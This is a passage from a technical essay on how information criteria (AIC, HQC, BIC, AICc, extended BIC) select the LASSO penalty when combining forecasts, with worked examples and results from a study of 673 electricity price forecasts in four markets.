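Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) show in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* that a grid isn't strictly necessary. Between two points where the set of active forecasts changes, k stays the same while the RSS falls as λ decreases. The λ with the lowest score is therefore always one of those points, and the LARS algorithm finds them all. In the three-forecast example, C is the only active forecast between λ = 18 and λ = 8. The RSS is 4.6 at λ = 13 and 2.0 at λ = 8, with the same k. A coarse grid will usually miss the exact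 minimum and may skip some sets of forecasts.

When a new outcome arrives, the window moves forward and the whole procedure repeats. Uniejewski and Maciejowska move their 182-day window one day at a time through 916 test days. In their notation, each hour of the day has its own weights, which would mean about 440,000 LASSO fits per market. Cross-validation would take even more computation, because it needs several fits for each λ.

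The best λ can change from one window to the next, and Nicholson and Yan warn that a fixed grid may not suit data in which the relationships shift over time. Even a change in price level can make a fixed grid unsuitable, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the data.

In *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, Ziel and Weron (2018) apply the LASSO to past electricity prices rather than to forecasts. They avoid the scale problem by rescaling the outcome and every explanatory variable to unit length. No inner product can then exceed 1, so all weights are zero once λ reaches 2, whatever the price level.

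### How large the charges are

Adding one more active forecast lowers the score only if it reduces T ln(RSS/T) by more than c. The RSS must therefore fall by a fraction of more than 1 − e^(−c/T), which is close to c/T when the window is long. The table gives c for several window lengths, with the required fall in the RSS in brackets.

| T | AIC | HQC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (33%) | 0.95 (17%) | 1.61 (28%) |
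| 20 | 2 (9.5%) | 2.19 (10.4%) | 3.00 (13.9%) |
| 182 | 2 (1.1%) | 3.30 (1.8%) | 5.20 (2.8%) |
| 4,368 | 2 (0.05%) | 4.25 (0.10%) | 8.38 (0.19%) |

The last row is for 182 days of hourly prices with one set of weights for all 24 hours. Pooling the hours this way raises BIC's penalty per nonzero coefficient from 5.20 to 8.38, even though the data cover the same 182 days.

With 20 quarters of survey data, HQC is only slightly stricter than AIC, and the two will often select the same λ. Despite its reputation for strictness, BIC penalizes each parameter less than AIC does when T is 7 or less, and HQC does so when T is 15 or less. AIC would therefore be the strictest of the three at five quarters, the length at which Diebold and Shin's windows began.

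These percentages include more than the new forecast's own contribution. Lowering λ to admit a forecast also relaxes the shrinkage on all the forecasts already active, which reduces the RSS too. A nearly useless forecast can therefore come in because the good ones needed a smaller penalty.

### A worked path

Suppose the LASSO has produced four candidates on a 182-day window. The figures are invented, and the lowest score in each column is in bold.

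| Active forecasts (k) | RSS/T | T ln(RSS/T) | AIC | HQC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 9.9 | **15.6** |
| 8 | 0.88 | −23.3 | −7.3 | **3.1** | 18.4 |
| 20 | 0.78 | −45.2 | −5.2 | 20.8 | 58.9 |
| 60 | 0.49 | −129.8 | **−9.8** | 68.1 | 182.4 |

With 8 forecasts, for example, the HQC score is −23.3 + 3.30 × 8 = 3.1. From the same four fits, BIC selects 3 forecasts, HQC selects 8 and AIC selects 60.

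A criterion that adds less than 2.05 per forecast would select 60 forecasts, one that adds between 2.05 and 4.65 would select 8, and one that adds more than 4.65 would select 3. AIC adds 2, which is just low enough to select 60. No value would select 20, because the first term falls by more per added forecast between 20 and 60 than between 8 and 20.

In the AIC column, the score falls, rises and falls again as λ decreases. If the grid had ended at the λ that gives 20 forecasts, AIC would have selected 8 forecasts instead of 60. The smallest λ in the grid is therefore a tuning choice, even though the method is supposed to be automatic. For the same reason, stopping the search as soon as the score starts to rise is unsafe.

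The criteria don't always disagree this much. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani compared BIC with Mallows's Cp, which selects the same model as their version of AIC, on a standard diabetes data set. With ten explanatory variables, both criteria selected the same seven. When adding squares and products of these variables brought the total to 64, Cp selected 15 and BIC selected 11.

### What each criterion is for

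Hirotugu Akaike proposed AIC in the early 1970s as a guide to prediction. In an ordinary regression with k explanatory variables, fixed in advance, and noise of variance σ², the RSS is on average (T − k)σ², because the coefficients partly fit the noise. If the same coefficients were used to predict new outcomes at the same values of the variables, the expected sum of squared errors would be (T + k)σ². The RSS is therefore too low by 2kσ² on average, and AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient makes up the difference.

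Gideon Schwarz's BIC, from 1978, instead approximates how probable each model is given the data, assuming all the models were equally probable beforehand. This depends on the model's fit averaged over all the coefficient values that seemed plausible at the start. As the number of observations T grows, the share of those values that fit well shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for each coefficient. The score is on a scale of minus twice the logarithm, so each factor of 1/√T adds ln T to it.

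In 1979, Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn looked for the smallest penalty per variable that would still lead to the true model. When an ordinary regression with a long window gains one useless variable, T ln(RSS/T) falls by an amount that behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. This amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however long the window is. At T = 182 it exceeds HQC's penalty about 7% of the time and BIC's about 2%, and both percentages go to zero as T grows.

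The ln ln T term in HQC's penalty comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. As the number of observations T grows, the apparent benefit of a useless variable rises and falls, and its highest peaks grow like 2 ln ln T. A penalty slightly above that rate will eventually exclude the variable for good. The usual HQC penalty is exactly at this boundary. BIC's larger penalty also excludes the variable, but BIC needs more data to select a variable that is useful but weak.

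Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) give the technical names for these aims in *lassopack*, a guide to LASSO software. BIC is *consistent*, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it approaches one as the sample grows. AIC is *loss efficient*, meaning that the squared error of the model it selects comes as close as possible to that of the best candidate. They cite Yuhong Yang's 2005 proof that no criterion can be both.

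Large-sample theory favours AIC for forecasting, where the aim is small errors. The true model would be the list of forecasts with nonzero optimal weights, and such a list means very little in a pool of 673 nearly identical forecasts. The theory is little guide when the window has fewer observations than forecasts, and all three criteria can fail there.

### Why counting the active forecasts is enough

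Akaike's argument assumes that the user fixed the k variables in advance. The LASSO picks its forecasts from a pool of hundreds, which gives it many more chances to fit noise. In a simple example from Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, someone finds the variable most correlated with the outcome and then regresses the outcome on it. This procedure estimates one coefficient but uses more than one degree of freedom.

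For any method of fitting, the *degrees of freedom* are

df = Σ cov(ŷₜ, yₜ) / σ², summed over the T periods

where ŷₜ is the fitted value for period t. This measures how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the outcomes. It is zero if the fitted values are constants chosen beforehand, and T if they simply reproduce the outcomes. On average, the RSS is too low by 2σ² × df as a guide to the error on fresh outcomes. A criterion for prediction should therefore charge 2 for each degree of freedom, not for each coefficient.

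Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani prove that the LASSO's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of active forecasts, so the observed number, k, is an unbiased estimate of them.

An artificial example with 100 useless forecasts shows why. The forecasts are uncorrelated with each other, their columns have unit length, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so each least-squares weight is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. One rule keeps every weight beyond ±2 at its full size and sets the rest to zero. The other, the LASSO with λ = 4, keeps the same forecasts but moves their weights 2 closer to zero.

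| Rule | Average number of active forecasts | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights beyond ±2 in full | 4.6 | 26 |
| LASSO, λ = 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Forecasts pass the threshold here only because they happened to match the noise. The first rule keeps all of that accidental match, while the LASSO removes most of it. In the words of *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), the "surplus" from searching exactly offsets the "deficit" from shrinking. In the same paper's simulations of 100 data sets, best-subset selection, which searches without shrinking, used about 9 degrees of freedom when it selected slightly fewer than 3 variables on average.

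Some users let the LASSO select the forecasts and then re-estimate their weights by least squares. That undoes the shrinkage, so k understates the degrees of freedom and the criterion's penalty is too small. Swanson and Zeng's search through all subsets has the same weakness, although it matters less with only a few forecasts.

The best-scoring model on a LASSO path also isn't always the best-scoring subset of variables. Zhang and colleagues compared selection by BIC along the path with selection by BIC over subsets, using the adaptive LASSO, which penalises variables less if their initial estimates are large. Their simulations had 20 variables, of which 6 mattered. When the variables were uncorrelated, the two methods almost always selected the same number of variables. When the variables were correlated, as forecasts in a pool are, the results often differed. Even with 600 observations,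 the two methods selected the same model in only 56 of 100 trials.

The proof by Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani assumes that the forecasts are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover pools with N greater than T. Two later papers cover this case. Tibshirani and Taylor (2011), in *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*, make no assumption about the explanatory variables. If there are several solutions, the right count is the number of linearly independent forecasts with non-zero weights. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) proves that the number of non-zero weights in one particular solution is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom.

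The criteria also require normal noise with constant variance and no correlation between periods. Forecast data often violate these assumptions; electricity prices, for example, have spikes and calm spells. Ahrens and colleagues note that information criteria are less robust to such violations than cross-validation is.

The result also assumes that λ was fixed beforehand. A user who computes scores for 20 values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest score has searched a second time, and the score doesn't penalize that search. An unbiased count can also be wrong in any one window. In the example with 100 useless forecasts, the count has a standard deviation of about 2, so a user could easily see 2 active forecasts or 7.

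Even a criterion that chose the best penalty for prediction would select some useless forecasts, because excluding them under the LASSO requires a stronger penalty. Suppose we change the example so that one of the 100 forecasts is very good, with a true weight far above any threshold. Shrinkage reduces that weight too, which adds to the error. The expected squared error is smallest at a λ of about 3.9, where roughly five useless forecasts are active alongside the good one. At λ = 5.6 the average number of useless forecasts falls to a half, but the expected error is 45% higher.

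### With and without an estimate of the noise

The criteria also exist in a second form:

RSS/σ² + c × k

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani use this version, divided by the number of observations. Both versions come from the normal distribution, for which minus twice the log-likelihood is T ln σ² + RSS/σ² plus a constant. If the user knows σ², only the second term changes with λ. If not, substituting the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² for a given set of weights, RSS/T, leaves T ln(RSS/T) plus a constant.

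The two forms differ in how much a new forecast must reduce the RSS to be added. When σ² is fixed, the reduction must be at least c × σ². In the logarithmic form, it must be about c × RSS/T, which shrinks towards zero as the fit approaches perfect. In the worked path, the reduction AIC requires in this form falls from about 2 with 3 active forecasts to about 1 with 60. Some of the improvement in fit is overfitting, so the logarithmic form makes it easier to add forecasts to a combination that already has too many.

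The form with a fixed σ² avoids this, but the user must supply a value for σ². With few variables, the user can estimate it from the residuals of a least-squares regression on all of them, as Zhang and colleagues did. When forecasts outnumber observations, that regression usually fits the data exactly, so its residuals are all zero and can't be used to estimate σ².

Ziel and Weron's appendix gives the rule that Uniejewski and Maciejowska adopted for the 673 electricity price forecasts. It isn't the logarithmic one. The score is

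RSS + c × k × σ²

with the same three charges. (The appendix speaks of maximising this score, which must be a slip for minimising.) They describe σ² as the variance of the residuals, estimated by the sample variance. The wording leaves open whether each λ has its own estimate or all share one, and this can affect the choice. The next table gives the number of forecasts that each version would select from the worked path.

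| Score | AIC | HQC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T ln(RSS/T) + c × k | 60 | 8 | 3 |
| RSS + c × k × σ², with σ² = RSS/T for each λ | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| RSS + c × k × σ², with σ² = 1.0 throughout | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| RSS + c × k × σ², with σ² = 0.5 throughout | 60 | 8 | 8 |

If each λ has its own estimate of σ², the score becomes RSS × (1 + ck/T). On the logarithmic scale, the total complexity penalty is then T ln(1 + ck/T), which is always less than ck. The difference is small for a few forecasts but grows with their number. For 60 forecasts, BIC's total penalty drops from 312 to 182. With a single estimate for all λ, halving σ² has the same effect as halving c. At σ² = 0.5, BIC's effective penalty per forecast is 2.6, lower than HQC's ordinary 3.3.

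## What goes wrong when forecasts outnumber observations

If the pool has more forecasts than the averaging window has periods, a LASSO with a small enough λ can reproduce the past almost exactly. The RSS then approaches zero and ln(RSS/T) falls without limit. The criteria's penalty for active forecasts cannot exceed c × T, because the LASSO never needs more than T of them. AIC, HQC and BIC are therefore all lowest at this overfitted end of the path, and they select it unless the grid of λ values stops before reaching it.

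The three-forecast example with two known outcomes shows the problem in miniature. Below λ = 8 its RSS is λ²/32.

| λ | Active forecasts (k) | RSS | T ln(RSS/T) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.005 | −12.0 | −8.0 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.00005 | −21.2 | −17.2 |

In the last three rows, AIC's complexity term stays at 4, and every tenfold cut in λ lowers the score by another 9.2. The same happens in larger windows. Once T forecasts are active, the residuals shrink in proportion to λ, so a tenfold cut lowers T ln(RSS/T) by 2T ln 10, or 838 for a window of 182 days. With 182 active forecasts, the complexity term is 364 under AIC, 600 under HQC and 947 under BIC.

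Homrighausen and McDonald (2016), in *Risk estimation for high-dimensional lasso regression*, call the logarithmic criteria unusable when candidates outnumber observations, though they say the literature often recommends them for this case. In their simulations with 30 observations and 150 candidate variables, only one of which mattered, AIC chose the unpenalised end of the LASSO path at all four noise levels. BIC's heavier penalty on model size does not prevent this failure. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) reports simulations with 80 candidates, five of them relevant. BIC kept about 50 to 61 variables when there were no more observations than candidates, and about 8 when there were more.

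Uniejewski and Maciejowska took their selection procedure from Ziel and Weron, who score each λ by RSS + c × k × σ². This score has the same defect if σ² is estimated separately for each λ. It then equals RSS × (1 + ck/T), which is zero for a perfect fit and positive for any other. If the same σ² is used for every λ, a perfect fit has a score of c × T × σ², and the defect disappears.

### When the score starts to fall

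The trouble begins well before the fit is perfect. Suppose every forecast is useless and the user adds them in a fixed order by least squares. With k forecasts the RSS averages (T − k)σ², so one more lowers it by a fraction 1/(T − k). The first term of the score falls by about T/(T − k) and the charge rises by c. Adding the forecast pays if T/(T − k) is greater than c, that is, if

k > T(1 − 1/c)

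For T = 182, this gives 91 forecasts under AIC, 127 under HQC and 147 under BIC. Past that point, each further useless forecast lowers (improves) the score on average, and by more than the one before. The score falls below its level with no forecasts at about 145 forecasts for AIC, 174 for HQC and 181 for BIC.

In very short windows there may be no safe range. At T = 5, HQC adds 0.95 for each selected forecast, which is less than the average improvement in fit from even the first useless one. A long window can remove the problem. With the 4,368 pooled hourly observations, AIC's threshold would be 2,184 forecasts, well above the 673 in the pool.

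The LASSO searches the pool for forecasts that fit well rather than adding them in a fixed order, and this search makes the problem worse. If 673 useless forecasts were independent of one another, the one that happened to fit best would lower T ln(RSS/T) by about 11 on average, twice the penalty BIC adds for one forecast. That figure assumes the forecast gets its full least-squares weight, which the LASSO doesn't give it. The figure is lower for a pool of near-copies, which offers far fewer independent chances of a good fit.

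Shrinkage counteracts this at first, since a forecast enters with a weight of zero. But as λ falls, the weights of all active forecasts grow, and the RSS keeps falling even when few new forecasts enter.

An artificial case shows the net effect. It extends the earlier example from 100 useless, uncorrelated forecasts to 182, in a window of 182 periods. If z is a forecast's least-squares weight, the LASSO's RSS is the sum over all forecasts of the smaller of z² and (λ/2)². Replacing the random quantities with their averages gives the last two columns of the table.

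| | Fixed order: score starts to fall | Fixed order: score drops below that of no forecasts | LASSO: score starts to fall | LASSO: score drops below that of no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 91 | 145 | 25 | 46 |
| HQC | 127 | 174 | 85 | 137 |
| BIC | 147 | 181 | 118 | 169 |

So the least-squares thresholds are too optimistic here, especially for AIC. Early on the LASSO path, each active forecast lowers the first term by nearly 2, which almost cancels the 2 that AIC adds. AIC's score therefore rises by only about 3 before it starts to fall, a rise that random variation could easily hide, while BIC's score rises by about 280.

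The useful forecasts in a real pool usually create a second low point in the score early on the path, where a few good forecasts have entered and the rest have not. A user who finds a sensible number of active forecasts has found this low point. Whether it is also the lowest score depends on the smallest penalty in the grid.

### The bottom of the grid

When a perfect fit is possible, the choice of the smallest λ on the grid matters even more than it did in the worked path. On the earlier grid, where each λ is about 30% smaller than the one before, every step down lowers the first term by 132 once 182 forecasts are active in a 182-day window. Adding two or three smaller values to the grid can therefore change the selection from a handful of forecasts to 182, the most the window allows.

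If users don't set the smallest λ to consider, their software sets it for them. Homrighausen and McDonald worked with two R packages, lars and glmnet. The lars package follows the path all the way to λ = 0, while glmnet uses a grid of λ values. They found glmnet numerically unstable at small λ when variables outnumber observations. The same criterion applied to the same data can therefore select a few forecasts in one package and a saturated combination in the other.

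When the forecasts are nearly identical, the LASSO reaches a perfect fit only at a smaller λ. To match the noise, it has to exploit the small differences between forecasts with large weights of opposite sign, which the penalty rules out until λ is very small. A grid of λ values that would reach the perfect fit with 673 varied forecasts may therefore stop well short of it with 673 similar ones. The forecaster then avoids the perfect fit because of where the grid happens to end, not because the criterion rejects it.

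If the selected λ is the smallest on the grid, an easy check is to extend the grid to smaller values and select again. If the selection moves to the new smallest value, the grid's lower limit has been determining the choice. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the score may still fall at values of λ below the extended grid.

### The corrected AIC

A better remedy is a charge that grows as k approaches T. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai proposed one for ordinary regression in 1989, building on work by Nariaki Sugiura from 1978. Their corrected AIC, or AICc, is

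T ln(RSS/T) + 2T(k + 1)/(T − k − 2)

AICc comes from the same argument as AIC, without the large-sample approximation. The sum of squared errors on new outcomes averages (T + k)σ². The likelihood divides this sum by the estimated noise variance, RSS/T, which is too small because the model has fitted some of the noise. The ratio averages T(T + k)/(T − k − 2). Subtracting T, which is the same for every λ, leaves the AICc penalty.

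With few forecasts and a long window, the penalty for adding a forecast is close to AIC's. The next table gives the penalty for one more forecast at T = 182, alongside the average gain in fit from adding a useless forecast under least squares.

| Forecasts already active | AIC charge | AICc charge | Average gain from a useless forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
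| 91 | 2 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 2 | 76 | 5.7 |

AICc's penalty for model size continues to outweigh the improvement in fit as more forecasts are added, so the score no longer turns down. On the hypothetical path in the previous section, AICc selects 8 forecasts, while AIC selected 60.

The formula's denominator is zero at k = T − 2 and negative at k = T − 1, where the penalty term becomes a large negative number and so favors the fit. A program has to exclude both cases explicitly.

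Flynn, Hurvich and Simonoff (2013), in *Efficiency for Regularization Parameter Selection in Penalized Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, tested the criteria on the LASSO. In one design the outcome depended on four variables, but they withheld one from the candidates, so no candidate model could be the true one. They divided the selected model's squared error on new data by that of the best model on the same path, so a value of 1 means the selected model did as well as the best one. The table gives medians over 1,000 samples.

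| Observations | Candidate variables | AIC | BIC | AICc | 10-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 68 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 90 | 37.6 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 200 | 178 | 49.8 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 400 | 354 | 64.9 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

(Cross-validation chooses λ by the errors on observations left out of the fit. The tenfold version leaves out a tenth of them at a time.)

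AIC performs well when there is about one candidate forecast for every three observations, but disastrously when there are nine for every ten. More data doesn't help if the number of candidates grows with it. BIC's median loss is about 30% in every row. The paper attributes this weakness to selecting too few variables, but also lists BIC among the criteria that sometimes overfit catastrophically. In a second design, with uncorrelated candidates, AIC's ratio was only between 2 and 3 when there were nearly as many candidates as observations.

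They recommend AICc or tenfold cross-validation. They prove that AICc is asymptotically as good as the best choice of λ, but only if the number of candidates becomes negligible relative to the number of observations. They say that this result does not extend directly to larger pools, and even their hardest case had fewer candidates than observations. For a pool of 673 forecasts and a window of 182 observations, the argument for AICc rests on the form of its penalty term and on simulations.

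### Charging for the size of the pool

AICc would apply the same penalty to a forecast picked from a pool of 10 as to one picked from a pool of 673. BIC's penalty doesn't depend on the size of the pool either, and its assumption that all models are equally probable beforehand makes this worse. A pool of 673 has 673 subsets with one forecast and 226,128 with two, so under that assumption the model is 336 times as likely to contain two forecasts as one.

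Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, changed this assumption. Their extended BIC adds a term for the number of subsets of size k:

T ln(RSS/T) + k ln T + 2γ ln C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts from N, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the user sets. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary BIC, while γ = 1 gives every subset size the same prior probability. Ahrens and colleagues use a simpler version with the extra term 2γk ln N.

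For N = 673, T = 182 and γ = 1, the extended BIC's penalty for the first forecast is 18.2, which is 13.0 more than BIC's. Ahrens and colleagues set γ by default to 1 − ln T/(2 ln N), which is 0.60 here. In their version, the total penalty per forecast is then 2 ln N, or 13.0. The best of 673 independent useless forecasts would bring an average gain of 11 by luck alone, so a penalty slightly above that makes sense as protection against a search.

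The extended BIC does not protect against a perfect fit, because it still contains ln(RSS/T), which falls without limit as RSS approaches zero, while its penalty is still finite at k = T. In the exact version, the extra penalty for each added forecast falls as k rises, from 13 for the first to about 2 for the 182nd, because the number of subsets grows more slowly. In the earlier least-squares calculation, the score starts falling towards minus infinity at about 158 forecasts, compared with 147 for ordinary BIC and 172 for the simpler version, whose extra penalty per forecast is constant. The extra penalties in the exact version total 779 for 182 forecasts, less than the 838 by which one tenfold cut in λ lowers the score.

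The theory behind the extended BIC excludes this part of the path by assumption. In *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, Luo and Chen (2011) prove that the criterion finds the true variables when it compares only models up to a fixed multiple of the true model's size. Their practical procedure also first reduces the candidates to fewer than the number of observations, and in their simulations they keep half that number. A forecaster who uses the extended BIC needs a similar cap on k.

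Ahrens and colleagues compared both repairs with the originals in a case with 220 candidate variables and 200 observations. Twenty of the variables mattered, and neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| | Variables selected, σ = 1 | Variables selected, σ = 5 | RMSE on new data, σ = 1 | RMSE on new data, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 179 | 195 | 2.08 | 13.8 |
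| BIC | 22 | 177 | 1.09 | 12.8 |
| AICc | 26 | 23 | 1.08 | 5.4 |
| Extended BIC | 21 | 15 | 1.10 | 5.4 |

With 100 candidates instead of 220, AIC selected only 33 to 39 variables. With little noise, BIC does as well as the repaired criteria, because the 20 useful variables create a deep minimum early on the path. With more noise, that minimum is shallower and the perfect fit has a lower BIC. At σ = 3, BIC selected 92 variables on average, which probably mixes samples where it stopped near 20 with samples where it went nearly to the end of the path. BIC could therefore work well for months and then fail in a volatile period.

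AICc and the extended BIC predicted about equally well in this simulation, although AICc selected six to eight useless variables and the extended BIC fewer than one. The simulation had only slightly more candidates than observations, so it is weak evidence about how either criterion would perform with a pool nearly four times the size of the window.

### Estimating the noise separately

Homrighausen and McDonald prefer to remove the logarithm. They score each λ by RSS + c × k × σ², using the same estimate of σ² for every λ. To estimate σ², they first choose a λ by cross-validation, then divide the RSS at that λ by T − k.

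Assuming σ² = 1 instead of estimating it led to poor selection whenever the true value was far from 1. With the cross-validated estimate and AIC's complexity penalty, the method predicted adequately in all the simulations, which had 100 observations and between 200 and 1,000 variables. BIC's complexity penalty did better when the signal was weak and worse when it was strong. Tenfold cross-validation on its own also predicted well in most cases. Since the user has to run it anyway to estimate σ², the information criterion no longer saves any computation.

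Other methods estimate the noise and the weights together. *Scaled sparse regression* starts from the theoretical result that λ should be proportional to σ, and the *square-root LASSO* penalises the root of the RSS so that the right λ doesn't depend on σ. *Autotune* (2025) follows the same approach and describes AIC and BIC as unsuitable when variables outnumber observations. The square-root LASSO may be a poor choice for forecasters, because Homrighausen and McDonald found that it predicted badly when the variables were highly correlated.

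### Whether BIC can find the true forecasts

BIC is often favored because it is consistent, meaning that it finds the true model as T grows, but the standard proof holds the number of candidate forecasts fixed. *Tuning parameter selection in high dimensional penalized likelihood* (2016) shows that if the number of candidates grows exponentially with the sample size, the criterion's penalty per parameter has to grow with a power of the logarithm of the number of candidates. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln T, which doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

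A more basic difficulty is that BIC can only select a set of forecasts that appears on the LASSO path, and the true set may not be there. As Ahrens and colleagues explain, the LASSO recovers the true set reliably only under the *irrepresentable condition*, which limits how closely the useless forecasts can resemble the useful ones. When the useful forecasts all have positive true weights, the condition requires that the coefficients from regressing each useless forecast on the useful ones sum to between −1 and 1.

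Pools built from different estimation windows are likely to break this condition. Suppose the best combination gives equal weights to the 100-day and 102-day windows, and the 101-day forecast is almost exactly the average of the two. Regressing the 101-day forecast on the other two then gives coefficients of about 0.5 each, which add up to the limit of 1. If the user standardises the forecasts, the sum rises slightly above 1, because an average varies less than its parts and standardising scales it up. The LASSO then selects the 101-day window first, however much data there is, and no information criterion can correct that.

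The 101-day forecast is as good as the combination it replaces, so the forecaster loses almost no accuracy. The aim was never to find the true set of forecasts, which probably doesn't exist. The 673 forecasts come from one simplified model of a market that keeps changing, and no estimation window is the true one. Flynn and colleagues consider it more realistic in many applications to assume that none of the candidate models is true, and in their simulations BIC's losses showed no sign of approaching the minimum as the sample grew.

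Consistency also concerns what happens as the record grows without limit, whereas a rolling window stays at 182 days. BIC may still be the best of the three basic criteria for a large pool. The reason would be that its penalty of 5.2 per nonzero coefficient happens to be high enough to avoid the perfect fit more often than AIC or HQC. A user could achieve the same by setting c to 5 directly.

### Dependent errors and changing conditions

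All these calculations treat each period as independent evidence. But year-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart overlap by three quarters, so a single shock affects several errors in a row. The forecasts also tend to change slowly.

Together these two kinds of persistence make a chance match between a useless forecast and the noise more likely. Suppose the correlation between successive values is a for the forecast and b for the errors, and that it dies out geometrically. For judging the forecast's weight, the window is then worth about

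T × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent periods. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, a window of 182 days is worth 78. The criteria still multiply ln(RSS/T) by 182, so they overstate the evidence for every forecast by a factor of about 2.3. The next table shows how often a single useless forecast would pass each charge under least squares.

| | Independent errors | a = 0.8, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 16% | 35% |
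| HQC | 7% | 23% |
| BIC | 2% | 14% |

With errors this dependent, BIC penalizes extra forecasts about as weakly as AIC does when errors are independent. AICc and the extended BIC don't help much, because both use the same first term and Luo and Chen's proof assumes independent errors. A perfect fit still takes the same number of forecasts, because that number depends on the 182 days in the window, not on the effective sample size of 78.

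Changing conditions also make the window less useful, because older observations describe market conditions that no longer hold. A shorter window drops those observations, but fewer forecasts are then enough to fit the remaining ones perfectly. Cutting the window from 182 days to 91 lowers AIC's least-squares threshold from 91 forecasts to about 46, while the pool still has 673.

Nicholson and Yan adjust λ after each new outcome, moving it in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. They choose the starting value by its one-step-ahead errors over a training period. This method needs no parameter count and no fixed grid after the start, so it doesn't favor a perfect fit to past data. However, they found that later values of λ depended heavily on the starting value.

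## The three criteria compared on 673 electricity price forecasts

Uniejewski and Maciejowska tried AIC, HQC and BIC on a pool of 673 electricity price forecasts, far more than the number of days in the averaging window. They compared each method with a single model estimated on the longest available history. With the penalty chosen by BIC, the LASSO lowered the mean absolute error by 9.7% on average over four markets. It lowered the error by 5.0% with HQC and raised it by 6.0% with AIC. The simple average of all 673 forecasts lowered the error by 6.6%, so the LASSO beat it only with BIC.

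### One model, 673 forecasts

In a day-ahead electricity market, traders submit bids until about noon, and an auction then sets a price for each hour of the next day. A forecaster has to predict all 24 prices that morning. The study covers Germany (the EPEX exchange), the Nordic countries (Nord Pool), Spain (OMIE) and the Commonwealth Edison zone of the American market PJM from January 2015 to December 2019. Uniejewski and Maciejowska left out 2020 because the pandemic had changed how the markets behaved.

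Every forecast in the pool comes from the same regression, fitted separately for each hour of the day. It predicts the price from

- the prices at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier
- the lowest, highest and last prices of the previous day
- the day of the week
- the grid operators' own forecasts of demand and, in Europe, of wind and solar output where these exist.

Before fitting, they transform each variable so that it follows a normal distribution, which limits the influence of price spikes, and they reverse the transformation afterwards.

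Only the length of the history varies, from 56 to 728 days. The regression has 15 or 16 coefficients, and a short history gives less precise estimates of them. With k coefficients, T observations and stable conditions, the expected squared error on new data is roughly (T − 1)/(T − k − 1) times the variance of the noise. For 15 coefficients, the factor is 1.38 at 56 days and 1.02 at 728. The typical error should therefore be about 16% larger with the short history, unless the market has changed enough to make old data misleading.

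The first forecasts used the first 728 days of data, and the next 182 days formed the first averaging window. The remaining 916 days, from 29 June 2017, were the test period. The table gives the MAE of individual forecasts over those days, in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM).

| Length of history | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 5.34 | 2.21 | 3.18 | 3.67 |
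| 364 days | 5.60 | 2.16 | 3.14 | 3.35 |
| 728 days | 5.88 | 2.24 | 3.26 | 3.31 |
| Ex post best | 5.14 | 2.16 | 3.10 | 3.30 |

In Germany, the forecasts became less accurate as the history got longer. In PJM they became more accurate, and the 56-day forecast was 11% worse than the 728-day forecast, close to what the approximation predicts for a stable market. In the other two markets, the error neither rose nor fell steadily with the length of the history. Nobody could have known these patterns in June 2017, which is the argument for combining the forecasts instead of picking one history length.

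### The results by market

The next table gives the change in MAE relative to the 728-day forecast, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO with BIC | −14.8% | −11.2% | −11.2% | −1.5% | −9.7% |
| LASSO with HQC | −11.1% | −7.0% | −9.1% | +7.1% | −5.0% |
| LASSO with AIC | −0.4% | +2.8% | +0.6% | +20.9% | +6.0% |
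| LASSO, ex post best fixed λ | −16.2% | −12.4% | −12.0% | −3.3% | −11.0% |
| Simple average of all 673 | −10.2% | −7.7% | −7.4% | −1.1% | −6.6% |
| Six chosen windows, equal weights | −13.9% | −12.1% | −10.6% | −3.1% | −9.9% |
| Six chosen windows, weighted by accuracy | −14.7% | −12.3% | −10.8% | −3.1% | −10.2% |

The benchmark for the percentage changes is the 728-day forecast, although the study's table captions call it the "simple average". The study's formula uses the 728-day forecast, and the MAE figures agree with the formula. If the captions were right, the simple average would show a change of zero.

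BIC came first, HQC second and AIC last in all four markets. In PJM, using AIC would have been a fifth worse than ignoring the pool and using the longest history. Uniejewski's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (2023), which reprints the study, cites a 2015 estimate by Hong that a 1% reduction in load and price forecasting errors is worth about $600,000 a year to a utility with a peak load of one gigawatt.

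### Against the simple average

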